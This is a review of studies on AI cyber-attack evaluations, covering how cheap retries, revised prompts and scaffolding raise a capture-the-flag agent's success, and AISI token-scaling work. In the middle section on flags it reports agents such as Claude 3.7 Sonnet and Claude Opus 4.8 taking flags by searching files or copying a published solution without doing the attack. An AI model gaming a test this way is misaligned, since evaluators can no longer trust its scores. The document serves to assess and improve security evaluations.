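Real attackers do use outside help. They can give an agent a web browser, study its failures and rewrite its instructions themselves, or use better training methods. Wei and colleagues agree, and say their figures therefore show only part of what is possible. That is true for the tasks they tested, since an attacker can ignore options that don't help, but it doesn't hold on a company's network, where defenders may be watching and a failed attempt can end the attack. The figures could be too low for a well-equipped attacker on a practice task and still be too high for an attack on a real company.

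## What the experiment on adapting attackers found

Wei and colleagues ran their experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They used an existing capture-the-flag agent from New York University (NYU) as the scaffolding, but removed the tool that let it give up. Each attempt could last up to 20 rounds, except when they were testing the effect of a different limit, and they normally recorded 12 attempts at each task.

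Their main set of tasks, InterCode CTF, comes from a competition for high school students. They dropped ten of its 100 tasks as unsolvable. Seven of these depended on competition servers, several of which had shut down. Two had the answer hidden in an image, and one lacked a file. They split the other 90 into 54 for development and 36 for testing, balanced by difficulty. The development tasks represented the copy of a target that an attacker might practise on. The researchers also used two harder sets: 200 tasks from NYU's annual student competition and the 40 tasks of Cybench, which come from four other competitions. They varied only the number of attempts and rounds on these two sets.

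### The 40% figure

The unmodified agent solved about 21 of the 36 test tasks (58%) on a single attempt. Wei and colleagues raised its success rate by more than 40% using eight GPU-hours, which cost less than $36. The increase is relative to the original 58%, so the new rate is about 81%, or 29 tasks.

The baseline allows one attempt at each task, which costs about $5 for the whole set at the paper's prices. The higher figure counts every task that the agent solved within as many attempts as the budget allowed. That comparison is fair for an attacker who can reset the target and try again, but most of the gain came from the extra attempts. According to the paper's appendix, the unmodified agent left an average of 6.99 of the 36 tasks unsolved after ten attempts. It therefore solved about 29, an improvement of 39%, without any change to its instructions, training or scaffolding.

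This weakens the criticism of earlier evaluations, because OpenAI and the two government institutes already reported results for ten or more attempts and so would have measured nearly all of this gain.

The test set is also small, with only 36 tasks, so each task is worth almost three percentage points. The paper's confidence intervals reflect only the variation between runs, not the choice of tasks, and a different set of 36 might have given a noticeably different result.

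### Comparing the five changes

The appendix counts the tasks that each version of the agent failed to solve, which allows a rough comparison.

| Change | Unsolved tasks before (of 36) | Unsolved tasks after |
|---|---|---|
| Ten attempts, same instructions | 15.08 | 6.99 |
| Ten attempts, instructions revised after each failure | 16.20 | 6.70 |
| 30 rounds per attempt instead of 20 | 16.20 | 15.10 |
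| Training on the agent's own successes (five passes through the data) | 16.20 | 16.80 |
| Scaffolding redesigned twice | 16.20 | 13.20 |

The "before" column gives two averages for the same agent. The paper doesn't explain the difference of 1.1 tasks, which may be chance. The difference matters because, measured against 15.08, the extra rounds made no difference, and the redesigned scaffolding saved about two tasks instead of three.

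Wei and colleagues rank revised instructions as the riskiest of the five changes. After each failure, the model writes one thing to stop doing and up to three things to try, and the software adds this advice to the task description. Revision's lead over plain repetition was largest after five attempts, when revision left 8.0 tasks unsolved and repetition left 8.9. After ten attempts, the lead had shrunk to 0.3 of a task. Wei and colleagues compare percentages, which makes the gap look wider, because failures fell by 58.6% with revision and 53.6% with repetition. Each percentage is measured from that method's own average number of failures after the first attempt. These averages differ even though the first attempt is identical in both methods, since the agent has no failure to learn from yet.

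Revision also takes more compute. Eight GPU-hours allow up to 15 attempts with revision or 33 with repetition. Later attempts take less time than the first because the agent skips tasks it has already solved. Wei and colleagues still rate revision higher at that budget, based on their chart of performance against compute. Their failure tables stop at ten attempts, when repetition was still solving slightly more new tasks per attempt than revision. With 18 more attempts than revision, repetition could easily make up 0.3 of a task. Revision does seem to find solutions sooner, but this is weak evidence that it is more dangerous.

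The redesigned scaffolding helped most on the first attempt. It eliminated the nearly three failures per run caused by output that the original scaffolding could not read, though failures from running out of rounds rose from 7.3 to 9.4. Much of the gain therefore came from fixing a poor fit between the model and its software. An attacker benefits from that fix as much as from any other improvement, but testers who had tuned the agent by hand might have made it before measuring a baseline. Continuing the redesign for nine iterations would have taken about 20 GPU-hours, far over the budget, and the result was no better (13.4 unsolved tasks).

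### The doubtful result on training

The researchers trained the model on its own successes. They ran the agent once through the 54 development tasks and kept the 33 successful runs as training data. They report that after five passes through this data, the model consistently beat the original on the test tasks, whatever the number of attempts. They call this surprising because the model had so few examples to learn from.

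Their failure table contradicts the claim, at least for a single attempt. The average number of unsolved tasks per run, which measures the same thing as the single-attempt success rate, was 16.2 before training, 16.8 after it, and 16.6 with ten passes. These differences are small enough to be chance, so the safest reading is that training did not clearly help on the first attempt. It could still have helped over several attempts if the trained agent failed on different tasks each time.

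After ten passes, however, the agent's attempts had become more alike. It got stuck repeating itself twice as often as before, and Wei and colleagues found that it did worse than less heavily trained versions when allowed many attempts. An attacker who trains a model this way may do slightly better on the first attempt but lose that advantage over later attempts.

### Harder tasks

On the two harder sets, extra rounds helped very little. Going from 10 rounds to 30 raised the average number of tasks solved per run from 2.0 to 2.5 of the 40 Cybench tasks, and from 5.1 to 6.8 of the 200 NYU tasks. The NYU increase is a third in relative terms, close to the 40% on the high school tasks, but it amounts to fewer than two additional tasks per run. The paper reports that further attempts also helped on these sets, with diminishing returns.

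Giving the agent more rounds mostly changed how it failed. On the NYU tasks, it ran out of rounds in 73 tasks per run instead of 131, but failures from unreadable output rose from 14 to 61, and failures from exceeding the amount of text the model could process rose from 13 to 32. The agent also sometimes got stuck. In one high school task with a limit of 60 rounds, it began repeating itself in the fifth round and continued until the end.

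Later models have largely overcome this weakness. The AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, a company that tests the security capabilities of AI models, gave agents far more tokens than usual. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, explains that extra tokens had rarely changed results until recently, because models lost track of their work and failed to recover from mistakes. Models released since November 2025 could use 10 to 50 times the usual number. AISI also gave its agents a way to condense their history, which addresses one of the failures in the 2025 experiment. For about 8% of its tasks, agents succeeded only when AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt.

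So the 2025 experiment probably understates how much extra rounds can help an attacker with a current model. AISI's runs also cost more, averaging around $10 each at the 50-million-token limit. At that price, $36 would pay for three or four runs at a single task, whereas in the 2025 experiment it paid for up to 33 attempts at each of the 36 tasks.

### Resettable and stateful targets

The experiment supports the paper's main claim for targets that an attacker can reset. A cheap series of attempts raised the number of tasks that a small, freely available model solved from 21 to 29, and a test that reported only the first attempt would have missed this gain.

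Adapting helped much less against stateful targets, where the researchers allow a single attempt. Redesigned scaffolding solved two or three more tasks, extra rounds solved about one more at best, and training solved no more, according to the failure table. The changes made before an attack also use the most compute. Training and the runs needed to collect and test the data took 7.1 of the eight GPU-hours. Wei and colleagues conclude that on a small budget the main risk comes from changes made during the attack, most of which require a target that can be reset.

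The experiment did not use an actual stateful target. It used the same high school tasks and counted only the first attempt. No account locked after a wrong password, and no defender blocked the agent's address. The development tasks also came from the same competition as the test tasks, so the agent had practised on problems very similar to those in the test. Few attackers could practise on such similar problems before breaking into a company. The gains for stateful targets were small, and they could be even smaller on a real network.

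### Whether a captured flag shows attack skill

All these scores count captured flags, but an agent can find a flag without carrying out the attack the task was meant to test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this by searching a computer's files. A model may also remember the flag from a solution posted online.

In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) ran six recent models on 240 tasks from four sets, including InterCode and Cybench, and traced how the agents had obtained 1,056 flags. For 72.9% of the flags, the record showed that the agent had carried out an attack. For another 10.9%, the agent had worked out the answer by reasoning, and human reviewers accepted the derivation. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support.

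In one Cybench task, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the target and instead copied the flag from a description of the solution in the organisers' public code repository. Agents recalled or looked up only 17 of the unsupported flags, while another 151 flags had been exposed to them. A real intruder could also use an exposed password, but a remembered answer would not help against a new target.

The objection matters for the 2025 paper because its main result comes from InterCode. When Milner and colleagues gave credit only for attacks that the agent had carried out, scores on InterCode fell by an average of 29.8%, more than on any of the other sets. If shortcuts make up the same share of successes before and after an improvement, the absolute scores are too high but the relative gain of 40% still holds. But the share might grow, because each new attempt gives the agent another chance to find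 an exposed flag or guess the answer.

The 29.8% may not apply directly to the earlier experiment, which used different models and scaffolding. It also relies on two language models' judgments of the records. Security researchers who rechecked 92 cases agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that an attack was genuine and 86.7% of the verdicts that the agent had not demonstrated one. Milner and colleagues also acknowledge that a real attack can look like a shortcut on very easy tasks, and InterCode contains many easy tasks.

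Milner and colleagues cite another study, *CTFusion*, in which agents solved 14.4% of the NYU tasks, which are older and public, but only 6.3% of tasks from live competitions. A test can therefore overstate a model's skill by using familiar tasks, even if it also understates what a persistent attacker could do with the model.

### How far evaluators have followed the advice

Wei and colleagues recommend that, at a minimum, evaluators raise the number of attempts and rounds until scores stop rising, and show that they have done so. They also want evaluators to assess stateful and resettable targets separately.

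AISI has moved a long way towards the first recommendation. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), AISI researchers plot success against the number of tokens used instead of giving a single score. They ran each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks five times, with up to 50 million tokens per run, and argue that all evaluators should publish such curves. If a curve is still rising where the test stops, readers can see that the score is only a lower bound.

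The token limit can greatly change a test's conclusion. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates how long a security task can take a skilled person before a model's success rate falls below 80%. For one recent model, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this estimate from about 40 minutes to about four hours. AISI now tests models at several limits and is trying to define the minimum for an informative test, partly by checking whether more computing power still lets models complete harder tasks.

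Cost is an obstacle to wider use. At $10 a run, five runs of each of the 71 tasks would cost about $3,500 per model. AISI found that each doubling of the budget raises success by roughly the same amount, so every further gain costs twice as much as the last. In March 2026 it also noted that some organisations reported the limits they set on their agents, but this was not yet consistent practice.

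Scores can also stop rising because a model has solved every task. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest of its narrow cyber tasks, with a budget of only 2.5 million tokens. A larger budget cannot reveal much more on such tasks, so evaluators need harder ones. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes one replacement, a set of 226 challenges based on real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, which leaves plenty of room for a better-equipped attacker to improve on either score.

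Evaluators have done less to account for the other changes an attacker can make. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept their methods simple and did not design scaffolding for particular tasks. Their agents did learn from failure in one respect, since they got feedback from the software on whether an answer was correct and could use it to try again within the same run. This is much like revising the instructions after a failed attempt. The researchers did not train a model on its own successes.

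The recommendation to assess stateful targets separately is harder to follow, and the word "stateful" causes confusion. McFadyen and colleagues found that spreading a budget over several separate attempts helped least on "stateful" tasks, meaning those where the agent works in an environment that keeps its changes during a run, such as a computer it can type commands into. The tester can still reset that environment and start again, so the finding does not show what happens when an attacker gets only one chance.

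AISI's simulated company networks are closer to the stateful case, because an attack on them is one long sequence of dependent steps. AISI reports that no model completed The Last Ones, a network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, on a budget of less than 30 million tokens. Extra computing power can thus help within a single attempt, though it barely did so for Wei and colleagues' small model. On a monitored network, a longer attack would also give defenders more time to notice it.

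Retries matter less as models succeed more often on the first attempt. The two OpenAI models that broke into the AI Security Institute's hardest network did so in every completed run, so an attacker using either model under those conditions would probably not have needed a second attempt.
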